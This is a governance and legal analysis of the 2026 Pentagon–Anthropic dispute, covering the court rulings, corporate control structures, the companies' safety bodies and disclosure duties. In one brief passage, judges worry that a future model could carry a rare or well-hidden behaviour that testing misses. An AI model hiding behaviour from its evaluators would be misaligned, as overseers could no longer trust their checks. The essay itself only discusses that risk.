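The Commerce Department can restrict exports of sensitive technology. On June 12, 2026, it used that power to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

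The timing does not establish a link to the Pentagon dispute, although it raises suspicion. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests a broader concern about powerful models. Either way, a board should plan for government restrictions on its company's models, because losing the best ones for 19 days affects every customer, not only the Pentagon.

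### Qwest and the NSA

The best-known earlier claim that a company lost federal work for refusing a government request concerns Qwest, a phone company based in Denver. Joseph Nacchio, its chief executive, said that at a meeting on February 27, 2001, the National Security Agency asked Qwest to help with a surveillance program. He said he refused because he thought the program was illegal, and that the agency then withheld valuable contracts.

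Nacchio's account became public in court papers in 2007, after a jury had convicted him of insider trading. He wanted to show that when he sold his shares, he expected secret government contracts to support Qwest's results. The trial judge excluded the classified evidence, and no court decided whether the agency had retaliated. Nacchio had an obvious reason to make the claim, but a 2006 USA Today report makes it somewhat more believable. The newspaper reported that Qwest had refused to give the agency customers' call records after the September 11 attacks, while other large phone companies had agreed.

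The two cases differ most in how visible the pressure was. Trump and Hegseth announced Anthropic's punishment on social media and gave their reasons, so the company had something to challenge in court. An agency that awards a contract to someone else leaves much less evidence of pressure. If the request was classified, most directors might not know that the company had refused anything. A board should therefore ask why the company lost government work it had expected to win, and whether it had recently turned down a request from that customer.

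### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because only the D.C. Circuit can review exclusions under section 4713, and challenges to the other measures belonged in a district court. Section 4713 resembles the other law involved, but a few differences in wording are important.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
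| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | The same list, plus "extract data", but ending in "otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology products and the data on them |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one |

Lin read section 3252 as a law aimed at covert acts and hacking. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and a company does not become an adversary by bargaining stubbornly or asking questions.

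Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that its restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He held that this was enough under section 4713 to create a risk that someone would "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Good intentions did not matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings can both stand on this point.

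Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate", in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously", should mean a deliberately subversive and deceptive act. In her view, Congress did not write the law to punish a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would likewise have to accept the secretary's demands or risk designation.

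Henderson's reading is more convincing than the majority's. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover all of them, and the Pentagon could then choose which to exclude. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. But the majority also has a textual argument, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in 2010.

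#### The current model and the next one

The judges also looked at different versions of Claude. Lin gave most weight to the delivered model, which Anthropic can't alter or shut down.

Katsas worried more about future versions. At the May hearing he said AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon will keep needing new models, and Anthropic decides how to train each one. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined his opinion, called the technology "a fundamental black box" in remarks reported by Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

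Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides whether to use it. Testing can miss a rare or well-hidden behavior, so Katsas's worry is reasonable. But it is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, because the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

#### Speech and notice

The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, which the difference in statutes does not explain. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had raised a question about the retaliation claim in March, when the lawsuits were new.

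Lin considered the social media posts, which attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology, together with the contractor ban and the section 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the section 4713 exclusion. But both courts had Michael's memo, which cites Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the company's risk level had risen.

The speech and the refusal are hard to separate. Amodei had spoken publicly about AI safety for years without losing any government work, which supports Katsas. But Anthropic's usage limits were also old, and the Pentagon had worked under them without complaint, which supports Lin. The firm demand and the very public refusal were both new in February, and they came at the same time. Lin's account better explains why the government went so far beyond finding another supplier.

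The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. That holding relied partly on an August ruling by the D.C. Circuit itself in favor of Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". Katsas accepted the Pentagon's claim of urgency. He added that earlier notice would not have helped, because Anthropic had received the supporting documents on March 19, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration on June 3.

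#### What could still change

In April, the same three appeals judges had refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit was still pending on November 20. Morse predicts that the court will grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, has put the government's appeal of Lin's March injunction on hold to wait for the D.C. Circuit. For now, a developer's board should assume that the Pentagon can exclude a supplier over its usage limits if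 it uses the right statute.

### Is a refusal to sell a veto?

Hegseth's complaint about "veto power" is strongest on democratic responsibility, because a supplier that forbids a lawful use substitutes its own policy for that of elected officials. The supplier's limits may also be vague. A commander can't stop during an operation to ask whether a search for enemy agents counts as mass surveillance, and a wrong guess would break the contract.

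Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates when the military depends on the product. Joel Thayer is a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration. He filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, while fifteen supported Anthropic, including briefs from former military leaders and from employees of OpenAI and Google. Even Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

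The reply is that Anthropic could stop the Pentagon only from using Claude, not from carrying out the same operation with another model or its own analysts. Anthropic also knew more than its customer about how Claude fails, and a manufacturer that thinks a product unsafe for some purpose should be able to say so in the contract. The EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) goes further and argues that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's choice of safeguards as well as its statements about them.

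The reply that the government can buy from someone else is strongest before a contract is signed and weakest during a war. Once a model is part of a targeting system, a supplier that leaves suddenly can endanger people, and finding another supplier doesn't solve the immediate problem. Anthropic had largely met this concern by offering to help with a transition. After calling the company a risk, Hegseth required it to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

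A contract could settle much of this in advance. The supplier could promise not to withdraw its model during an operation and to continue service for six months after any dispute, while keeping the right not to renew. That would protect commanders from suddenly losing the model without requiring the supplier to accept every lawful use forever. People who think a private company should have no say would still object, as they would to any arrangement that lets the company decline the sale.

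### The refusal as a board decision

The Pentagon agreement was small for Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7 percent of the $14 billion annual revenue rate that Anthropic announced in February 2026, two weeks before the ultimatum.

The threatened losses were far larger than the revenue from the agreement. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that meant $3 billion, the loss would be 30 times the most the agreement could bring in each year. Anthropic made these estimates to win a lawsuit, but the government did not rebut them.

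Anthropic kept growing despite the government's measures. Fortune reported in November that its third-quarter revenue had reached $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The government had cited earlier growth as evidence that the company had suffered no real harm. Lin gave that argument little weight because her injunction had blocked most of the measures since March. But the section 4713 exclusion stayed in force throughout, so the growth suggests that Anthropic can survive without Pentagon business. It is weak evidence of how the ban on contractors would have affected the company.

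#### What the business judgment rule would protect

The rule would protect a board that knew all this and still refused. The directors could reasonably have thought that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, that customers and researchers would leave if the company gave in, or that one concession would bring further demands. They could also have thought that the contractor ban was illegal and that a court would stop it, as one did.

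If Amodei refused on his own and the other directors learned of it from the news, they could argue that they had left such matters to him. They would probably escape liability, but the business judgment rule would not protect them, because it covers only decisions and they had made none.

The three-day deadline is a poor excuse for being unprepared. The Pentagon had been asking Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" since the fall, so the directors could have discussed a refusal weeks earlier, with legal advice on each possible penalty. If they first discussed it after the February 24 meeting, they or the managers who briefed them had waited too long.

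#### What is known about the board's part

Amodei, who issued the refusal on behalf of the company, was a director, so at least one board member took part. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes his emails, the February 24 meeting and the public statement in detail, but does not mention the board. It does not show whether the directors met before February 26, what advice they received, or whether they voted.

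Chris Liddell, a former deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board in mid-February. He may have known better than the other directors how seriously to take the threats, though his part in the decision, if any, is unknown.

#### Refusing quietly or in public

In February, Anthropic chose to refuse the terms and to do so publicly. A board should consider these two choices separately. If Lin is right, the publicity brought on the worst penalties, and Anthropic might have lost only the contract had it refused privately. Refusing privately would have helped little if Katsas is right that the refusal alone was enough to bring on those penalties. A private refusal would also have weakened Anthropic's later lawsuit, because its retaliation claim depended on its public speech.

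On February 27 Amodei sent employees a memo that called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying. The Information published it on March 4, and the government later cited it in court. The memo could not have caused the designation, since nothing suggests that the government had seen it by March 3. But Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei on the day it was published, and the leak probably made those talks harder. Directors can ask a chief executive to write messages to staff on the assumption that the customer will read them.

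### The change to Anthropic's safety policy

On February 24, the day Hegseth issued his ultimatum, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause the training or release of a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that such a promise made little sense while rivals were advancing quickly.

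The shared date led people to suspect that Anthropic had changed the policy to please the Pentagon. CNN cited an unnamed source who said the change was unrelated to the talks. That is weak evidence, but the content of the change also suggests it was unrelated. Hegseth wanted control over how the military could use Claude, while the pause commitment governed when Anthropic could build and release new models. Dropping it gave him nothing he had demanded, and he blacklisted the company three days later. Lin's account of the negotiations doesn't mention the policy.

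An indirect influence is harder to rule out. Hegseth wanted the newest models quickly, and a supplier that might pause is less attractive to a customer who wants that. Still, Kaplan's explanation about competitors is enough to explain the change without any influence from the Pentagon. The best evidence of a connection would be board papers or emails that discussed pausing and the Pentagon together.

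The board's formal role also differed between the two decisions. If the October 2024 rule requiring directors to approve changes to the policy still applied in February 2026, they must have approved the end of the pause commitment. No known rule required their approval before managers refused the Pentagon, although the refusal put billions of dollars at risk within days.

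## Who controls the board: public benefit companies, trusts and founders

Directors who refuse a government's demand have to think about who can replace them. At most companies, stockholders can, and they may not like losing the government's business. Anthropic has given a trust the power to choose most of its directors, and OpenAI has given that power to a nonprofit foundation. Founders hold it at several of their competitors.

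### The balancing duty

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code requires directors of such corporations to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

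The law doesn't specify how much weight a board must give each interest. A board considering Hegseth's demand could count both the Americans whom an agency might watch and the soldiers who rely on Claude among the people affected. It could accept or refuse the demand and defend either decision as balanced.

Directors also have strong protection if they get the balance wrong. Under section 365(b), which is close to the business judgment rule, a balancing decision satisfies their duties if they were informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Section 365(c) protects their personal wealth when the company has waived money damages, because a failure to balance does not then count as bad faith or disloyalty without a conflict of interest, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). A plaintiff could still ask a judge to block a decision.

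Courts have barely tested these rules. Cooley describes *Drakes Landing*, a 2026 ruling about a student lender called MPower Financing, as the first written decision on how a plaintiff can overcome section 365(b). The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation don't have the usual duty to seek the highest price when they sell control. The case doesn't settle how a judge would treat a government contract. Akerman, another law firm, advises boards to record in their minutes how they weighed each of the three interests, which would take little effort and help protect a board with a three-day deadline.

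#### Who may sue

People affected by the company cannot enforce the balance, because directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can, and the Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires them to own at least 2 percent of the shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need only $2 million of stock when that is less than 2 percent.

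*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) puts the company's target valuation for its November stock offering at $1.4 trillion. Two percent of that is $28 billion, so the lower threshold of $2 million applies. That is about 0.00014 percent of the company. A wealthy individual could meet the threshold alone, and smaller stockholders may pool their shares to reach it.

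In February Anthropic was still private, so only the 2 percent test applied. At the $380 billion valuation it announced that month, plaintiffs would have needed to own about $7.6 billion of stock. Going public therefore made this kind of suit far easier to start, though no easier to win. A stockholder could sue because the directors gave the mission too little weight or too much. The threshold doesn't apply to ordinary oversight suits over illegal conduct, which a holder of a single share can bring.

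Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test of a public benefit company comes when the public benefit becomes costly, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Anthropic arguably faced that test in February, and its refusal was certainly costly. But the law would also have allowed it to give in. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that public benefit status lets directors weigh the public's interests without making them accountable to the public, and it offered the Long-Term Benefit Trust as the remedy.

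### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale to the public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the five classes, based on the October prospectus.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
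| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the directors whom the trust doesn't elect | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

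Amazon and Google are also Pentagon contractors with a lot of government business to protect. They hold Class N shares, so they can't vote to make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms, but they could use their position as suppliers of computing power to pressure it.

The founders' share is hard to weaken. New stock doesn't dilute it, and a founder who has given away 98 percent of their own stock still has a say in how it votes. If most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's stock. It disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

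The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, but one of those four seats was empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The trust's choices therefore held three of the six filled seats, which is not a majority. They were Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell. The other directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi. As chief executive, Dario Amodei broke ties, so he could have won a three-to-three vote.

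In late October, four of the trust's five seats were filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but Anthropic's board chose the first five. Law professor Kevin Frazier called the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

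#### How others can overrule the trust

The trust can elect and remove directors but can't tell them how to vote. A director it elected could vote to accept the Pentagon's terms even if every trustee objected, and the trustees could respond only by removing that director afterward.

Stockholders can also change the trust. Under the original rules, most amendments needed the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without it. Fortune (2026) called this power a "kill switch" in June. A lawyer writing on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance described it as a failsafe that protects stockholders, and noted that the required supermajority would grow over time.

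The October prospectus seems to have moved some of this power to insiders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, anyone trying to get around the trustees would need the support of people who work at the company. That makes an investor revolt less likely, but it also weakens the trust as a check on the founders.

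The agreement that governs the trust is not public, as loops points out, so investors can't fully judge how secure its powers are. The extent of those powers is also in some doubt. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but Anthropic's 2023 description gave it only a right to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. A dispute over two clauses in a Pentagon contract might not have counted as such an action, at least until Hegseth threatened the rest of the business.

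### Can the trust resist a government?

Anthropic designed the trust mainly to offset pressure from investors. It explained in 2023 that stockholders normally elect, remove and sue directors, which pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. The trust elects four directors, and investors angry about lost revenue can't vote them out.

Control of four board seats doesn't stop a government from canceling a contract, excluding the company from defense work or threatening to commandeer its product. Three days is also very little time for trustees with other jobs to learn about an ultimatum and act on it. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected the trust to focus on extreme events and stay out of ordinary commercial strategy. The February ultimatum could count as an extreme event, but nothing public shows that the trustees took part in the company's answer.

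The trust's best opportunity to act is before a crisis. Trustees could tell directors that they will not remove anyone for refusing a particular kind of demand, or that they will remove anyone who agrees to it without a board vote. They can also choose directors who have worked in government, such as Liddell. The trustees have at least been thinking about governments. When the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee, Anthropic quoted Shah as saying that the trust needed leaders who understood geopolitical competition.

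But a government can influence the trustees more easily than an investor can. Anthropic's rules bar them from having a financial stake in the company, but no known rule covers their ties to the government. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security, and Fontaine's think tank works on defense policy. Those ties may help the trustees better judge the Pentagon's needs, and could also give them more to lose personally in a public fight with it.

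Porcaro raises a more drastic possibility, that the government might take control of Anthropic by seizing stock. The Constitution doesn't exempt shares from seizure, but it requires fair compensation for private property. Anthropic's structure would make a fair price harder to set, because the two shares that together elect the whole board carry no right to profits. A court might value them at far less than the control they provide is worth. However, a president would need a law authorizing the seizure. The Supreme Court ruled against Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills in 1952 because no law authorized it.

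The government could also become a stockholder by agreement. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5 percent stake, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of OpenAI's restructuring by two advocacy groups. A stake of that size in Anthropic would easily meet the threshold for a balancing suit. The government could then sue the directors for turning down Pentagon business, even if it had no real prospect of winning.

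### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about 26 percent of OpenAI's operating company. It controls the company through a special class of stock, which gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Anthropic's trust has similar powers over four of the company's seven board seats.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and obtained undertakings from the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets a stricter rule than the ordinary balancing duty. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the stockholders' financial interests.

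The memorandum also preserves the powers of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a model's release even if the model passes OpenAI's risk thresholds. Otherwise the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, Stokel-Walker reports.

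The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board but may attend every meeting of the company's board. Delaware required OpenAI to appoint a second director who sits only on the foundation's board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI filled that seat in September 2026 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees.

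There is good evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for model delays twice, and that its requests for information had delayed other models. Not For Private Gain, however, found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", a description that leaves out the nonprofit's power to stop a release.

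#### Did any of this cover the Pentagon agreement?

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee reviewed the February agreement. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in September to say whether it had. The attorneys general had no right to advance notice of the agreement. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a change of control or of the company's mission, but this requirement does not cover government contracts.

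The committee had a reasonable claim to review the agreement. Its authority covers safety practices in the "development and deployment" of models, and putting a model on a classified network is a deployment. OpenAI also relied on its safety software to defend the deal. The company could answer that "all lawful purposes" was a commercial term, and that the committee deals with whether a model is dangerous rather than who buys it. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security", so the undertakings don't settle which view is right.

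If the agreement was a safety issue under that definition, the directors had to ignore the revenue and any financial harm to stockholders from Pentagon retaliation. Otherwise, they could weigh both. A board in this position should decide which rule applies before it discusses the contract, and ask its lawyers to write down why.

The overlap between the two boards weakens the foundation's control in practice. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit tax law expert, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who also sit on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The undertakings could also change. Fortune quoted a skeptic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify them to help it sell stock to the public. OpenAI could not end the memorandum without California's agreement.

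### Founders and ordinary stockholders

Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a little over half the votes at Alphabet through shares that carry ten votes each, although Sundar Pichai runs the company. Mark Zuckerberg has around 60 percent of the votes at Meta, where he is also chairman and chief executive. Elon Musk has similar control at SpaceX.

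Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling stockholder. Their shares carry one vote each, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns less than a tenth of the company. Large investment funds hold big stakes in both companies, but none can choose the board alone.

SpaceX is unusual because it was a large defense contractor long before it owned an AI developer. It launches military and intelligence satellites, and in April 2025 the Space Force awarded it launch work expected to be worth $5.9 billion, about 30 times the $200 million ceiling on xAI's Pentagon agreement. If xAI refused a demand about Grok, the Pentagon could threaten SpaceX's much more valuable launch business.

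The Pentagon depends on SpaceX in turn, because it would struggle to replace the company's rockets. In June 2025 Trump threatened Musk's government contracts during a public quarrel. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the Dragon capsule, which carries NASA's astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. No board seems to have delayed the threat or its withdrawal. SpaceX may therefore have more bargaining power over Grok than Anthropic had over Claude, but Musk alone decides whether to use that power.

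### One demand at seven companies

Suppose the Pentagon gives each company three days to drop its ban on using purchased location data to track Americans, and threatens to exclude any that refuse from defense work.

| Company | Who decides within three days | Who can reverse the decision | Who can remove the deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, or the board if it takes up the question | A majority of the directors | The trust, for four seats; the founders' share controls the vote for the other three |
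| OpenAI | Sam Altman, or the company's board | The company's board; perhaps the safety committee, if it treats the ban as a safety issue | The foundation's board, which consists mostly of the same people |
| Alphabet | Pichai, or the board | The board | Page and Brin, if they vote together |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board on paper | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX | Musk | The board on paper | Musk |
| Microsoft and Amazon | The chief executive, or the board | The board | Stockholders, usually at the annual meeting |

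In the first three days the companies would look much alike. The chief executive would answer the Pentagon, and only the other directors would have a practical chance to overrule that answer. At Meta and SpaceX even that chance is slim, because the chief executive can replace the directors.

The differences over the following weeks would be in how quickly stockholders could replace directors. Delaware lets stockholders act by written consent, without a meeting, unless the company's charter forbids it, so a trust, a foundation or a pair of founders might be able to replace directors in an afternoon. Thousands of ordinary stockholders need a meeting and weeks of notice. Microsoft's and Amazon's directors would probably keep their seats until the next annual vote, and by then the stockholders might have lost interest.

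Replacing directors can also reverse a refusal to sell more easily than it can reverse an agreement to sell. A new board can tell the Pentagon that the company is now willing to sell, but if the old board signed a contract, the new one has to perform it, renegotiate it or break it.

A board can use its power to remove a chief executive and still have to reverse the decision. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman on November 17, 2023. Employees revolted, investors pushed for his return, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Trustees or foundation directors who wanted to replace a chief executive over a military contract would have to expect similar resistance, and at Anthropic the staff might well side with the founders.

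Founder control protects a company that wants to refuse the Pentagon. Zuckerberg could do so without fear that unhappy stockholders would remove him. But founder control also gives the government a single person to persuade or threaten, and that person may have other businesses at risk. A company like Microsoft has no such person, though its directors know stockholders can replace them, and it has far more government business to lose than Anthropic did.

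### Did structure decide the two answers?

In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Ofer Eldar of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School argue that corporate structure may help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to the Pentagon. In their view, Anthropic exists mainly to pursue safe AI, and its trust is there to govern the company, not to collect profits. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring made the company a source of income for a foundation that gives money away. OpenAI can therefore present a Pentagon contract as revenue that will eventually pay for medical research, an argument Anthropic cannot make.

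The theory has some merit. Anthropic risked far more revenue than its Pentagon agreement was worth, which is easier if investors can't choose most of the board. OpenAI removed its caps on investors' profits and hopes to sell stock to the public, so it had good reasons to avoid the same dispute.

The timing is a problem for the theory, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their military policies a great deal while their basic structures stayed the same. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in January 2024, almost two years before the restructuring, when its nonprofit was still supposed to keep the business focused on the mission. It also won its first large Pentagon award before the restructuring. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its military restrictions without giving up the trust.

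OpenAI's undertakings also suggest the opposite result. They say directors may consider only the mission on safety issues. If that rule applied, it should make OpenAI less willing than Anthropic to trade a limit for revenue. The founders' 50.1 percent can't explain Anthropic's answer either. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the company's leaders had never had extra voting power before.

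Google, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon, which include both founder-controlled and widely held companies, all reached classified agreements with the Pentagon. Anthropic is the only company known to have refused. With only one refusal, nobody can separate the effect of Anthropic's unusual structure from the effect of its unusual leaders by comparing the companies.

Anthropic's leaders also built its governance structure. They founded the company after leaving OpenAI and designed it around their own views about AI risk. People with those views would be more likely both to create a trust and to refuse the Pentagon, so the two would tend to occur together even if the trust had no influence on the refusal.

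The public evidence better fits a difference in judgment. Amodei and Altman had similar worries about surveillance and weapons, but Amodei insisted on explicit bans while Altman relied on existing law and technical controls. Neither is known to have cited instructions from a trust or a foundation.

The different ways Anthropic and OpenAI supplied models to the Pentagon probably mattered too. Without its contractual bans, Anthropic would have had little control over a model it had already delivered. OpenAI expected to keep running its own safety software, so it could give up more in the contract and still believe it had kept its limits.

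Anthropic's governance structure probably did more to protect the company's refusal than to cause it. An investor who wanted Amodei to give in could not quickly replace the directors the trust had elected. There would be reason to give governance structure more credit if minutes showed that the trustees had pressed the board to hold firm, or that OpenAI's safety committee had approved the Pentagon's terms.

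## Disclosure, audits, shareholder votes and lawsuits

The board minutes that could show what directors at Anthropic and OpenAI did in February are private. Outsiders can still examine a board's conduct through securities filings, stockholder votes, lawsuits and audits. These checks work fairly well on a company's decision to sell to the military, because most of the facts are unclassified, but poorly on what an agency later does with the model.

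### What companies must tell investors

A company publishes a prospectus before it first sells stock to the public and files regular reports afterward. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires it to describe its main risks, significant lawsuits and any dependence on important customers, including governments. The company must also disclose any material part of its business that the government can terminate. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

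Military AI contracts are often too small to clearly require disclosure to investors. If Google earned the full $200 million allowed under its 2025 Pentagon agreement in a single year, that would be about 0.05 percent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. (*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data from securities filings, gives that revenue as $403 billion.) Alphabet therefore has no clear duty to tell investors which terms Google accepted.

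SEC rules bar companies from putting classified information in their filings. A company that omits information for this reason files a statement from the responsible agency confirming that it is classified. Under a 1977 law, an agency head with presidential authority can also give a company a written exemption from the usual bookkeeping rules for its national security work. The agency must send the intelligence committees of Congress a yearly summary of these exemptions, but investors don't see it.

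Investors may still learn that a secret program is losing money. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin reported a $950 million loss on a classified aeronautics program without identifying it, and stockholders sued the same month. Financial reports are less likely to reveal misuse of an AI model, because the misuse may cost the developer nothing until someone leaks it.

### The Pentagon dispute in Anthropic's prospectus

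Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26. International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026) reports that government agencies provide less than 1 percent of the company's annual revenue, so the contracts alone would hardly have needed a mention. Anthropic disclosed its dispute with the government because it could hurt the rest of the business. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the company's warning that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions". In June, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of two models, Anthropic had to switch them off for every customer to be sure of complying.

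*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a further warning that, however the lawsuits end, customers may delay or skip purchases or demand extra contractual protection. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also expects its views on AI safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. Anthropic told investors it would keep speaking out on AI policy anyway. That statement may help its directors later, because people who bought the stock in November can't easily claim the political consequences surprised them.

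The prospectus and Anthropic's court filings can both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. In the filings, Anthropic estimated the possible damage to 2026 revenue in the billions of dollars. The 1 percent figure excludes defense contractors and other companies that buy Claude, and an injunction had blocked most of the government's measures since March. But a plaintiff's lawyer would compare the prospectus with the filings, so Anthropic's directors needed to do the same before they approved the prospectus.

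Directors also have a personal reason to read the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, closely. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company and each of its directors if the statement contains a material falsehood or misleading omission. Investors don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, but a director can avoid liability by showing that he or she investigated reasonably. This standard is much stricter for directors than the one in an oversight suit, where the plaintiff has to prove bad faith. However, section 11 covers only misleading disclosure, so directors who approve a reckless military contract aren't liable under it if the filing describes the contract accurately.

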